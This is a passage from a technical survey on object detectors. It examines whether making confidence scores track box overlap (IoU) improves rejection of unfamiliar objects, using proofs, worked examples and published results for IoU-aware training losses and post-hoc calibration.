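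They also checked which measures rank detectors correctly. As a reference, they computed calibration errors on only the one box per object that the matching algorithm selects, which requires the labels. Across three sets of images, their own measure had an average correlation of 0.95 with this reference. With a fixed threshold of 0.30, D-ECE reached 0.93 and LaECE0 reached −0.64, so LaECE0 tended to rank the detectors in reverse. These figures are weaker evidence against LaECE0 than they appear, because each correlation is computed from only four detectors and the reference leaves out the surplus false positives that LaECE0 counts.

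The same omission limits the object-level error as a guide to rejection. The error sums over labelled objects, so it leaves out any box that overlaps none of them. If a detector labelled every giraffe "horse" with a score of 0.96, its object-level calibration error would not change as long as those boxes overlapped no labelled object.

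## The formal argument: what calibration on familiar objects does and does not imply

Some researchers treat calibration and caution about the unfamiliar as a single property. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), for instance, starts from the view that a well-calibrated classifier should have low confidence both when it is wrong and when it meets a class it never learned. For a detector whose scores follow IoU, the argument from the first section has three steps:

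1. A score that follows IoU on familiar objects draws on evidence of how well the box fits, such as how close the object's outline comes to the sides of the box.
2. Unfamiliar objects give the detector weaker evidence of fit, because it learned what a good box looks like from horses, cows and people.
3. Boxes on unfamiliar objects therefore get lower scores than boxes on familiar ones, and a threshold removes more of them.

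A high correlation between score and IoU does not establish the premise about evidence. Large boxes tend to have higher IoUs, since an error of a few pixels lowers their IoU less. A detector that gave larger boxes higher scores would show some correlation without using any evidence of fit, and it would also give a high score to a giraffe in close-up. Training for correlation does not rule this out. Kahraman and colleagues add to the usual training loss a term equal to 1 minus the correlation between score and IoU over the positive boxes. This term shrinks whenever the correlation rises, regardless of which visual cue produces the rise.

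Experiments would have to show whether unfamiliar objects really give weaker evidence of fit, since an unfamiliar object can have a very clear outline, as a giraffe does against an open sky. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that weak evidence produces a low score. A network computes a score for every input, and that score need not be low when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

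### A higher threshold

Calibration could also help without lowering any unfamiliar object's score. Lee and colleagues express both rejection metrics, AUROC and FPR95, in terms of each unfamiliar box's rank, which is the share of familiar boxes that score below it. AUROC is 1 minus the average rank, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar boxes that rank above the lowest 5% of familiar boxes. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar boxes. If better calibration raises their scores, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar boxes rises too, and fewer unfamiliar boxes pass.

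The made-up test with 25 boxes in the first section had an AUROC of 0.84 and an FPR95 of 60%. Two of its 20 ID boxes scored 0.60, which set the threshold. If those two boxes fit well, with IoUs of 0.85, and better calibration raises their scores to 0.85, the threshold moves to 0.85 and only the OOD box with a score of 0.95 still passes. FPR95 then falls to 20%, while AUROC rises only to 0.87.

But if the same two boxes fit badly, with IoUs of 0.40, calibration would lower their scores to 0.40 and the threshold with them. Four of the five OOD boxes would then pass, for an FPR95 of 80%, and AUROC would fall to 0.82. When every score equals its IoU, the threshold is the IoU that 95% of the familiar boxes reach. Calibration therefore helps in this way only if the detector had been giving low scores to familiar boxes that fit well. The more common complaint about conventional scores is that they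 are too high for loose boxes, and in that case overlap calibration lowers the threshold.

Pairs of boxes make the effect on AUROC easy to count. Call a pair corrected if the ID box scores higher than the OOD box only after the change, and spoiled if it scored higher only before. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the identity:

change in AUROC = share corrected − share spoiled + ½ × (share tied after − share tied before)

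In the favourable version of the example, each of the two raised boxes overtakes the OOD box at 0.70 and breaks its tie with the one at 0.60. Out of 100 pairs, four more are correctly ordered and two fewer are tied, so AUROC rises by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. A pair can change order only if its scores move relative to each other by at least the original gap between them, so calibration that shifts scores by a few hundredths cannot reorder pairs that were far apart.

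### Why one recalibration function changes nothing

Much of calibration research adjusts a trained detector's scores with a function g fitted on held-out data. Suppose g is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always becomes a higher score, and suppose it applies to every box. Write s for the score of a random ID box and o for that of a random OOD box. Then

AUROC = P(s > o) + ½ P(s = o)

Because g is strictly increasing, g(s) > g(o) exactly when s > o, and g(s) = g(o) exactly when s = o. AUROC depends only on the probabilities of these two events, so it does not change. For FPR95, let t be the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID boxes. A box passes t exactly when its new score passes g(t), so the new threshold accepts the same boxes, familiar and unfamiliar, and FPR95 does not change either.

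So a detector can go from badly calibrated to perfectly calibrated without getting any better at rejecting unfamiliar objects. *proxymate* (2026), which proves the same result for scores in general, concludes that poor separation calls for retraining, new features or a different model. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) also proves the converse, that if two scores have equal AUROC for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar data, one must be a strictly increasing function of the other. Any other change to the scores will alter AUROC for some data, but the theorem does not determine whether it will rise or fall.

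The proof requires g to depend on the confidence score alone. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It meets this condition when each class has its own yes-or-no score, but not when the probabilities of several classes must add up to 1. For example, one box might have class probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.40 and nearly 0. A temperature of 2 changes their highest probabilities to about 0.47 and 0.55, which reverses the order of the boxes. Temperature scaling of a detector such as Faster R-CNN can therefore change AUROC somewhat, depending on how each box's remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

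### Class-wise functions, ties and fixed thresholds

Kuzucu and colleagues fit a separate calibration function for each class, which also breaks the proof's assumptions. Suppose a real horse scores 0.70 and a giraffe labelled "cow" scores 0.80. If the detector is overconfident about cows and underconfident about horses, calibration might lower the giraffe's score to 0.60 and raise the horse's to 0.75, which corrects their order. If the detector had labelled the giraffe "horse", the same functions would have raised its score and could have moved it above real cows that had outscored it. The outcome depends on which labels the unfamiliar objects receive, and this cannot be learned from calibration data without unfamiliar objects. Average precision would not detect these changes in order between classes, because it ranks boxes within each class, while AUROC pools all classes.

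Lee and colleagues illustrate how large such effects can be with groups based on size instead of class. Their acceptance score is a distance from the features of known classes, and a greater distance counts as less familiar. In their artificial example, half the boxes are small and half are large. The distance averages 10 for small familiar boxes and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar boxes lie 2 further out in each group. Four kinds of pair are equally common:

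| Familiar box | Unfamiliar box | Chance that the unfamiliar box is further out |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 0.92 |
| Large | Large | 0.92 |
| Small | Large | about 0 |
| Large | Small | about 1 |

The average is 0.71. Ranking each box only against familiar boxes of its own size keeps the order within each group and raises AUROC to 0.92.

On real images, the ranking helped in one case and hurt in another. With a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs, ranking by size raised the AUROC of the distance from 74.2% to 91.8%. With a Deformable DETR trained on driving scenes, ranking by size and by contact with the image border lowered it from 95.8% to 94.8%. In the second case, only 2.7% of the familiar boxes touched the border, compared with about a third of the unfamiliar ones, so border contact had helped to separate the two groups, and the ranking removed that difference.

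The extreme case is a function that applies only to OOD items. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) studied an uncertainty score for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Adding one empty answer option to every question changed all the scores without changing their order, so AUROC stayed at exactly 0.581. Adding it only to the OOD questions raised AUROC to 0.851, although the model's predictions had not changed. A detector's calibrator cannot single out the OOD boxes, but a class-wise function comes close to doing so if most of the unfamiliar objects receive the same label.

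The proof also fails when calibration creates ties, as isotonic regression can do because its flat steps map different scores to the same value. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that these ties cannot lower AUROC on the calibration data in a two-class problem, because the method merges neighbouring scores only where their order was wrong. This guarantee applies only to the labels used for fitting. A detector's calibrator uses box IoUs as labels, whereas rejection depends on whether an object is familiar, so the guarantee does not extend to rejection.

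Suppose three horses score 0.78, 0.81 and 0.82, with IoUs of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The scores rank the horses in the reverse order of their IoUs, so isotonic regression gives all three a score of 0.75. An out-of-distribution giraffe at 0.79 falls on the same step of the fitted function and also gets 0.75. Two of the three horses scored higher than the giraffe before calibration, but all three now tie with it, so AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If the giraffe had scored 0.815, AUROC would have risen from 0.33 to 0.50. Ties also make thresholds coarser, because a threshold must accept or reject every detection on a step together.

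The results of Kuzucu and colleagues show a small loss of ranking. Average precision stayed at 44.1 after Platt scaling, which creates no ties, but fell to 43.7 after isotonic regression fitted to LaECE's targets, probably because of tied scores.

Even a strictly increasing function can change which boxes a system rejects if the threshold stays the same. In the 25-box test, squaring the scores while keeping the threshold at 0.60 cuts the number of accepted OOD boxes from three to one and the number of accepted ID boxes from 19 to 17. A threshold of 0.90 on the original scores accepts the same 18 boxes, so the apparent improvement comes from a stricter threshold. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) proves that decisions stay the same only if one chooses the threshold again on the transformed scores.

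Calibration still helps someone who must set a threshold. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.7 has the same meaning for every detector, so a user can choose it without a new set of labelled images. But calibration only helps the user choose a point on the trade-off between rejecting familiar horses and accepting unfamiliar giraffes, and does not improve the trade-off.

### No constraint on unfamiliar objects

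The invariance proof does not apply to retraining, because retraining can reorder boxes. Even so, no calibration result on ID data alone can guarantee any level of AUROC, because a correlation or calibration error depends only on the boxes used to compute it. For example, two detectors could give identical outputs on every image of familiar objects but treat giraffes, which are unfamiliar to both, differently. If one gives every giraffe a score of 0.01 and the other gives every giraffe 0.99, the first rejects giraffes almost perfectly and the second accepts them all, yet their LaACE0 and every other measure of agreement on familiar images are the same.

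A real network processes a giraffe with the same weights as a horse, so its outputs on giraffes are not arbitrary. The premises about evidence of fit are a guess about how the network's behavior on horses carries over to giraffes, and that guess needs a basis other than the calibration result. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives this explanation for why a training penalty improved the calibration of image classifiers on familiar data without helping them detect OOD images.

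Theoretical work on OOD detection is consistent with this argument. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn the task in some settings, and identify conditions under which it is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that learning can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap.

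Confidence can provably rise as inputs become stranger. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) describes an earlier theorem about networks made of piecewise-linear units, a common design. Under certain conditions, multiplying a single input variable by an ever larger factor drives the probability of one class towards 1. Temperature scaling would not prevent this, because the gap between the raw outputs grows without limit and dividing it by a constant only slows the growth. Photographs of giraffes do not contain such extreme values, so the theorem does not predict how a detector will score them.

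Calibration can fail to carry over even when the classes stay the same. Isotonic regression fitted on COCO images reduced Deformable DETR's LaECE0 on other COCO images, but raised it from 16.4% to 17.2% on photographs of the same classes from a different collection. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the increase to fitting the function only on in-distribution data. There is therefore little reason to assume that calibration on familiar classes will hold for unfamiliar ones.

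### Six boxes

Better overlap calibration can make rejection worse, as the following example shows. A detector produces four true positives on horses, with IoUs of 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55, and two OOD boxes on giraffes, which share one score. There are 4 × 2 = 8 horse-giraffe pairs, and accepting at least 95% of the horses means accepting all four.

| Scores of the horses | Score of both giraffes | LaACE0 on the horses | AUROC | FPR95 |
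|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With scores between 0.87 and 0.90, the detector is overconfident about its loose boxes, but every horse scores higher than both giraffes. Making the scores equal to IoU removes the calibration error and lowers the last horse to 0.55, below both giraffes. Two of the eight horse-giraffe pairs are now in the wrong order, so AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. Any threshold that keeps this horse also accepts both giraffes.

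If the giraffes score 0.20 instead, every horse scores higher than every giraffe, with the horses' scores unchanged and still perfectly calibrated. If the giraffes score 0.96, like the real giraffe labelled "horse" in the first section, the order is reversed. The Spearman coefficient between the horses' scores and IoUs is 1 in all four rows. Neither this correlation nor the horses' calibration error determines the AUROC, because both are calculated from the horses alone.

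A single recalibration function could not have produced the drop to 0.75. Any increasing function that changes 0.87 to 0.55 must also change 0.60 to 0.55 or less, which at worst creates ties with the last horse. The drop requires a change in training that spreads out the horses' scores and leaves the giraffes' scores unchanged. Training can affect the two groups differently. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 image classifiers with the same architecture and found that some training methods designed to improve accuracy increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

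In this example, the two goals conflict because overlap calibration requires a low score for a horse in a loose box, while rejection requires a score high enough to keep the horse. The conflict disappears only if giraffes score lower than even the loosest boxes on horses. The premises suggest only that giraffes score lower than horses on average, which is a weaker condition.

### Unfamiliar objects in the calibration data

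Suppose the calibration data include the two giraffes, whose boxes overlap no real horse and so have an IoU of 0. If LaACE0 is zero on all six boxes, both giraffes must score 0 while every horse keeps a positive score, so AUROC is 1.

Reducing the error without reaching zero does not guarantee this. In the first row of the table, LaACE0 over all six boxes is (0.05 + 0.04 + 0.23 + 0.32 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 6, or about 0.31. In the second row it is 1.20 / 6 = 0.20. The detector in the second row is better calibrated on the mixture of horses and giraffes but worse at rejecting the giraffes.

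Requiring scores to match IoU only on average within each bin is a weaker condition still. The six IoUs add up to 3.0, so their mean is 0.50. If the four horses score 0.495 and the two giraffes 0.51, the mean score is also (1.98 + 1.02) / 6 = 0.50. With 25 equal bins between 0 and 1, all six boxes fall in the same bin, so LaECE0 is zero. But every giraffe scores higher than every horse, so AUROC is 0.

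A zero LaECE0 on mixed data limits how many unfamiliar boxes can score highly. In a bin with a mean score of 0.9, the mean IoU must also be 0.9, so at most 10% of the boxes can have an IoU of 0. When unfamiliar objects are rare, however, all of them can still score highly. For example, if the data contain only 100 giraffes, all with an IoU of 0, they can share a bin with 1,000 horses whose mean IoU is 0.88. The bin's mean score can then be 0.8, since 880 / 1,100 = 0.8.

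Exact agreement for each box is also out of reach, because a detector cannot work out the true IoU from the image with certainty. A more realistic ideal is a score equal to the average IoU of all boxes that look the same to the detector:

expected IoU = P(familiar) × expected IoU if familiar

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive a product of the same form for an ideal classifier trained with an extra class for outliers. The classifier's highest probability for a known class equals the probability that the input is familiar times the highest class probability given that it is familiar. They show that this product does not rank inputs in the same order as the probability of being familiar alone. That probability is the best possible score when the test outliers resemble those in training.

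The same holds for overlap. Suppose one box has a 90% chance of being on a familiar object, with an expected IoU of 0.50 if it is, and another has a 50% chance, with an expected IoU of 0.95. Their ideal overlap scores are 0.45 and 0.475, so the box more likely to be on an unfamiliar object ranks higher. If the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar objects were five times as large, the scores would be about 0.32 and 0.16, and the order would reverse. Overlap calibration on mixed data therefore comes closer to giving a good rejection score as the share of unfamiliar objects grows, but a detector calibrated for one share will be miscalibrated for another.

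The unfamiliar objects in the data must also resemble those the detector will meet later. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers to spread their probability evenly over all classes on a set of outliers. A house-number classifier trained with everyday photographs as outliers rejected nearly all images from three other sources. When the roles were reversed, a classifier of everyday photographs rejected 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%, while accepting 95% of familiar images. But its rejection of unfamiliar indoor and outdoor scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

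Ordinary calibration data already contain some outliers. When a detector labels a statue or a lamp post "horse", the box has a target of 0, as a box on a giraffe would. A function fitted after training can lower that box's score only by lowering the score of every horse box with the same score. Training can teach the detector to tell the lamp post from the horse, and some of what it learns may carry over to giraffes. Training that aligns scores with IoU on true positives alone includes no such boxes, so any benefit for rejecting unfamiliar objects depends entirely on how the detector generalises.

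## Experiments that make scores follow overlap

Applying a single increasing function to a detector's scores cannot improve its ability to reject unfamiliar objects, but changing its training might. Since 2018, developers have changed training to make scores follow IoU, mostly to raise average precision (AP). From 2022, other researchers designed training losses to improve calibration. Several of these methods brought scores closer to IoU on familiar objects. None of the studies measured how well detectors reject unknown classes, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

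### A separate prediction of IoU

Jiang and colleagues trained IoU-Net, a small network that predicts IoU, on artificial boxes. They made these boxes by randomly shifting and resizing every labelled box in the training images. The network learned to predict each altered box's IoU with the original from the image features inside the altered box. They discarded altered boxes with an IoU below 0.5 and sampled the rest evenly by IoU. Each class had its own predictor.

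IoU-Net then uses the predicted IoU to choose which box survives non-maximum suppression (NMS). Suppose one box on a horse has a class score of 0.95 and a predicted IoU of 0.70, and another has a class score of 0.90 and a predicted IoU of 0.85. Ordinary NMS keeps the first box. IoU-Net keeps the second and gives it the first box's class score of 0.95. The final score is therefore still a class score, and a threshold on it does not use the predicted IoU. A box on a giraffe labelled "horse" would likewise end up with the highest class score among the overlapping boxes.

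One could reject boxes by their predicted IoU instead, but the network was never trained to predict low values, because every training example overlapped a familiar object by at least half. Its output for an unfamiliar object, such as a giraffe, therefore depends entirely on how it generalises.

Jiang and colleagues also used the predictor to improve boxes by moving the sides of each box in small steps that raised its predicted IoU. This added 0.8 points of AP to Cascade R-CNN, a detector that already adjusts its boxes three times. Further rounds of the ordinary adjustment lowered AP slightly.

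*IoU-aware Single-stage Object Detector for Accurate Localization* (2019) went further and put the predicted IoU into the final score:

score = (class score)^α × (predicted IoU)^(1 − α)

With α at 0.5, a class score of 0.95 and a predicted IoU of 0.50 give a final score of about 0.69. Scoring boxes this way raised RetinaNet's AP by 1.1 to 2.2 points on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. The gain was 2.0 to 4.2 points at IoU thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, where ranking tight boxes above loose ones matters most. If the classifier mistakes a giraffe for a horse, a poorly fitting box can lower the final score, provided that the predicted IoU is also low.

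### IoU as the classification target

Quality Focal Loss, introduced in 2020, needs no separate predictor. Ordinary training gives the class "horse" a target of 1 for every positive box on a horse and 0 for background. Quality Focal Loss replaces the 1 with the IoU between the horse and the box that the detector currently predicts. For a box with IoU u and score s, the core of the loss is the cross-entropy

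−u log s − (1 − u) log(1 − s)

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score s is (s − u) / (s(1 − s)), where u is the box's IoU. The slope is zero only when s equals u, so a box with an IoU of 0.74 has the lowest loss at a score of 0.74. An additional factor gives more weight to boxes whose scores are far from their targets. VarifocalNet, from 2021, uses the same targets but gives more weight to positive boxes that fit well.

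With IoU targets, background boxes keep their target of 0, so the same loss trains the detector to score boxes by how well they fit an object and to give low scores to background such as lamp posts. This makes IoU targets more relevant to rejecting out-of-distribution objects than a loss applied only to positive boxes.

Kuzucu and colleagues later measured the overlap calibration of detectors trained in these ways. GFL is a detector built around Quality Focal Loss, and the ATSS detector serves as a comparison. All figures are percentages on COCO, before and after fitting isotonic regression to each class:

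| Detector | LaECE0 before | LaECE0 after | LaACE0 before | LaACE0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 19.1 | 8.5 | 34.0 | 24.1 |
| GFL | 13.7 | 8.3 | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| VarifocalNet | 13.9 | 8.3 | 25.8 | 24.6 |

Before calibration, the detectors with IoU targets have clearly lower errors than ATSS, though they differ from it in other ways too. After calibration, their advantage almost disappears, so most of it must have come from scores that were at a better overall level. A function fitted after training can make the same correction without reordering the boxes of a class, apart from ties. A lower calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a detector with IoU targets has learned to recognise poorly fitting boxes.

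### Ranking losses and Correlation Loss

Rank & Sort Loss, also from 2021, trains a detector to score every positive box above every background box, and positive boxes with a higher IoU above those with a lower one. It constrains only the order of the scores and sets no target values, so a detector can satisfy it and still be poorly calibrated. RS R-CNN, which uses this loss, had an LaECE0 of 19.7% before calibration in tests by Kuzucu and colleagues.

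The first requirement resembles AUROC, with background boxes in place of unfamiliar objects, so it seems more likely to affect rejection than the sorting of positive boxes does.

Correlation Loss, which Kahraman and colleagues introduced, optimises a correlation coefficient directly:

total loss = usual detection loss + λ × (1 − ρ(IoUs, scores))

Here ρ is the correlation between scores and IoUs over the positive boxes in a training batch, and λ sets the weight of the new term. If ρ is 0.4 and λ is 0.3, the term adds 0.18 to the loss. One version uses the concordance coefficient, which is highest when scores equal their IoUs, and another uses Spearman's coefficient, which depends only on their order. Ranks don't change smoothly with scores, so the Spearman version needs a smooth approximation of sorting to provide a gradient for training. Pearson's coefficient worked less well than either.

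The gradient of the new term reaches the part of the network that classifies boxes but not the part that places them. If it reached both, training could raise the correlation between scores and IoUs by making boxes less accurate. For a horse with a score of 0.6 and a box with an IoU of 0.9, for example, training could loosen the box instead of raising the score. Kahraman and colleagues tested this choice on Sparse R-CNN, which needs no NMS and had an AP of 37.7 without the new term. AP rose to 39.3 when the gradient reached only the classifier and to 38.9 when it reached both parts, but fell to 37.5 when it reached only the part that places boxes.

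This result depends on the loss. *IoU-aware Single-stage Object Detector* raised AP from 53.6 to 55.8 for the smaller of two networks by using the IoU predictor's loss to adjust the boxes as well.

Kahraman and colleagues also compared the main methods on ATSS, with the same images and basic network. The extra head in their comparison predicts how central a position is within an object rather than IoU. They used the concordance version of Correlation Loss.

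| Training of ATSS | AP | Image-level correlation (%) | Class-level correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss only | 38.7 | 27.3 | 40.3 |
| Extra head for centrality | 39.3 | 28.7 | 42.5 |
| Quality Focal Loss | 39.7 | 33.2 | 45.7 |
| Rank & Sort Loss | 39.9 | 30.9 | 43.2 |
| Correlation Loss | 39.8 | 31.6 | 45.2 |
| Quality Focal Loss + Correlation Loss | 39.9 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| Rank & Sort Loss + Correlation Loss | 40.2 | 33.6 | 46.1 |

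This is good evidence that training can raise the correlation on familiar objects, though the increase is modest. Class-level correlation rose from 40.3% to 45.7% with Quality Focal Loss and to 45.2% with Correlation Loss, so much of the mismatch between score and overlap among true positives remained.

Higher correlation did not always bring higher accuracy. Quality Focal Loss gave a higher correlation than Rank & Sort Loss but a slightly lower AP. aLRP Loss was meant to improve on AP Loss, but when used to train ATSS, it raised the correlation and lowered AP by 0.4 points.

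Among the detectors tested without Correlation Loss, DETR had the highest class-level correlation, at 47.0%. DETR is a transformer-based detector, and it was trained without any method for raising this correlation. Architecture can therefore affect the correlation as much as the loss does. If DETR rejected giraffes better than ATSS, we would need to vary the correlation within one architecture before attributing the difference to it.

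### Losses aimed at calibration

*Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training loss called TCD, which is the average of two terms. The first is the mean gap between score and IoU, |s − u|, over positive boxes, which is the formula of LaACE0 without the false positives. The second compares each class's average score over all positions in a training batch with the share of positions labeled as that class.

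The two terms constrain the scores differently. Suppose two of 100 positions have the label "horse", and both boxes have an IoU of 0.7. The first term is zero only when both boxes have a score of exactly 0.7, for a total of 1.4. The second is zero when the horse scores at all 100 positions add up to 2. Both terms can be zero only if the horse scores at the other 98 positions, none of which has that label, add up to 0.6.

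With FCOS, a one-stage detector, TCD lowered D-ECE on the Cityscapes street scenes from 15.1% to 9.4%. D-ECE does not measure how well a box fits beyond the IoU threshold. When Kuzucu and colleagues measured overlap calibration for Deformable DETR on COCO, TCD barely changed LaACE0 (from 27.1% to 26.7%) and slightly raised LaECE0. On Cityscapes, TCD raised LaACE0 from 26.0% to 31.7%, though they had to write their own version of TCD for that test. Penalizing the gap between score and IoU in training therefore does not guarantee a smaller gap on new images.

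*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan, 2023) presents MCCL, a method that runs part of the detector several times on each training image, with random units switched off each time. If the predicted box moves a lot between runs, its certainty is low. One term of the loss matches this certainty to the box's IoU. The other term averages the class confidence with a similar certainty for the class, and matches the result to how often each class occurs.

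The overlap term therefore trains the box's certainty to follow IoU, and affects the confidence score only indirectly. Both terms had small effects on COCO, where D-ECE was 15.42% without MCCL, 15.12% with only the overlap term, 15.00% with only the class term and 14.94% with both. The gains were larger on some other datasets. On PASCAL VOC, for example, D-ECE fell from 11.88% to 6.02%. MCCL also lowered the confidence of incorrect detections on COCO, which is closer to what rejecting unfamiliar objects requires. But incorrect detections include loose boxes on familiar objects, such as horses, as well as boxes on unfamiliar ones, such as lamp posts. Rejection improves only if unfamiliar objects lose more confidence than familiar ones.

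The BPC loss, from Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, uses false positives explicitly. It sorts the detections in a training batch into four groups according to whether they are accurate (true positives) and whether they are confident (with a score of at least 0.5). In terms of counts, the loss is

log(1 + (accurate but unconfident + inaccurate but confident) / (accurate and confident + inaccurate and unconfident))

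Suppose a batch has six true positives, four of them confident, and four false positives, one of them confident. The loss is log(1 + 3/7), or about 0.36. It would be zero if all the true positives and none of the false positives were confident. Counts change in jumps, so the actual loss replaces them with sums that vary smoothly with the scores.

BPC lowered the D-ECE of Deformable DETR on COCO from 12.8% to 10.3%, while AP fell from 44.0 to 43.7. It is meant to separate correct boxes from incorrect ones, which includes lowering the score of a lamp post labelled "horse". It does not separate tight boxes from loose ones above the IoU threshold, and Kuzucu and colleagues accordingly found that LaECE hardly changed (13.1% against 13.2%).

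The changes that *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) makes to a detection transformer do not use IoU. A detection transformer refines its predictions through several layers, each of which produces a raw output for every class. Cal-DETR uses the variance u of these outputs across layers as a measure of uncertainty, and multiplies the last layer's output by 1 − tanh(u), a factor between 0 and 1. This shrinks the output towards zero, which moves the score towards 0.5. With a variance of 0.5, the factor is 0.54, so the score for an output of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.75, and the score for an output of −2 rises from 0.12 to 0.25.

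Cal-DETR's second change adds a term to the training loss. To compute it, Cal-DETR mixes each positive box's outputs with the average over all positive boxes and softens the labels to match. If the layers disagree more about giraffes than about horses, the first change would lower the scores of confident errors on giraffes, but it would also raise giraffe scores that were already low. Munir and colleagues did not test this.

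Kuzucu and colleagues report the following results, in percent, for Deformable DETR on COCO. They fitted isotonic regression to the D-ECE targets for the first column and to IoU for the other two.

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE0 | LaACE0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 12.7 | 27.1 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 13.0 | 26.7 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 12.4 | 25.5 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 11.6 | 24.6 |
| Isotonic regression after training | 1.3 | 7.7 | 23.1 |

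Cal-DETR improved overlap calibration more than TCD did, even though TCD has an overlap term and Cal-DETR does not. A simple function fitted after training improved it far more than any of the three losses did.

Some of the reported gains also came from weak baselines. The Cityscapes training set is about 40 times smaller than COCO's, yet earlier papers trained Deformable DETR for the same number of passes on both. Its D-ECE on Cityscapes was 13.8%, and Cal-DETR lowered this to 8.4%. Kuzucu and colleagues trained both detectors four times longer and on larger images. Deformable DETR then reached 2.9% and Cal-DETR 4.0%, so the longer training on larger images had reduced the error more than Cal-DETR's calibration method had. BPC's improvement on Cityscapes, from 13.8% to 9.9%, used the same undertrained detector as its baseline.

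*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) still uses TCD and Cal-DETR for comparison. It adapts both to a transformer that detects objects in 3D, and applies the TCD loss at every layer. It reports D-ECE at score thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 instead of only at 0.30, which makes it easier to see when a method is well calibrated at only one threshold.

### Calibration after training

A calibrator fitted after training needs a target for each box in a held-out set of labelled images. The targets are the values that make the chosen calibration error zero. For D-ECE, they are 1 for true positives and 0 for false positives. LaECE and LaECE0 use the IoU instead of 1 for true positives.

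A function of the score alone gives all boxes with the same score the same new score, even if their targets differ. Kuzucu and colleagues fit Platt scaling by minimising the cross-entropy between score and IoU. For boxes with the same score, this loss is lowest when the new score equals their mean IoU. Squared error, which isotonic regression minimises, is also lowest at the mean. In the earlier example of four boxes with a score of 0.8 and IoUs of 0.9, 0.74, 0.48 and 0, the ideal new score is 0.50 for D-ECE, 0.41 for LaECE and 0.53 for LaECE0.

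Platt scaling changes a score s to

new score = σ(a × σ⁻¹(s) + b)

where σ is the function that turns a raw output into a probability, σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data, with a not negative. Temperature scaling, the usual comparison in earlier papers, is the special case in which b is zero. It always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can never correct a score of 0.6 to 0.4. On Cityscapes, where the uncalibrated LaECE0 was 20.3%, temperature scaling fitted separately to each class reached 12.7%. Adding b lowered it to 9.6%.

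Kuzucu and colleagues' full procedure has three steps for each class. First, they choose the score threshold with the lowest LRP and discard the boxes below it, so that thousands of low-scoring boxes do not dominate the fit. They then fit the function to the remaining boxes. Finally, they choose a second threshold for the calibrated scores.

They applied this to 14 detectors, including several of the most accurate at the time. LaECE0 ranged from 10.6% to 34.4% before calibration, and from 6.7% to 8.9% after isotonic regression. UP-DETR, the worst calibrated, went from 34.4% to 8.2%, while its LRP changed by only 0.1 points. Overlap calibration can therefore improve greatly while the boxes and almost all of their order within each class stay the same. Because the order barely changes, such an improvement cannot make a detector much better at telling a giraffe labelled "horse" from a real horse.

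### Calibration data from another collection

Several papers had reported that calibration after training made detectors worse. Kuzucu and colleagues traced part of this to the data used to fit the calibrator. For a detector trained on COCO, earlier researchers had used a different dataset, Objects365. Kuzucu and colleagues tested both datasets with Deformable DETR, which had a D-ECE of 12.8% on COCO before calibration. Isotonic regression raised this to 14.2% when fitted on Objects365 and lowered it to 1.3% when fitted on held-out COCO images. AP was 44.1 in all three cases.

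The mismatch probably does not explain every failure. In the BPC experiments, Munir and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on validation images from Sim10k, a set of computer-game scenes, and tested it on other Sim10k images. D-ECE still rose from 10.3% to 15.7%. For a detector trained on Cityscapes, fitting the temperature on images from BDD100K, another set of driving scenes, raised D-ECE on BDD100K from 11.7% to 24.5%. Temperature scaling also seems to have been a poor choice of function, which made the training losses look better by comparison.

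### Calibration in place of duplicate removal

In *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023) proposed IoU-aware calibration, which uses the IoU between two predicted boxes to estimate whether a box is a duplicate. Despite its name, the method does not make scores follow the overlap with the true object.

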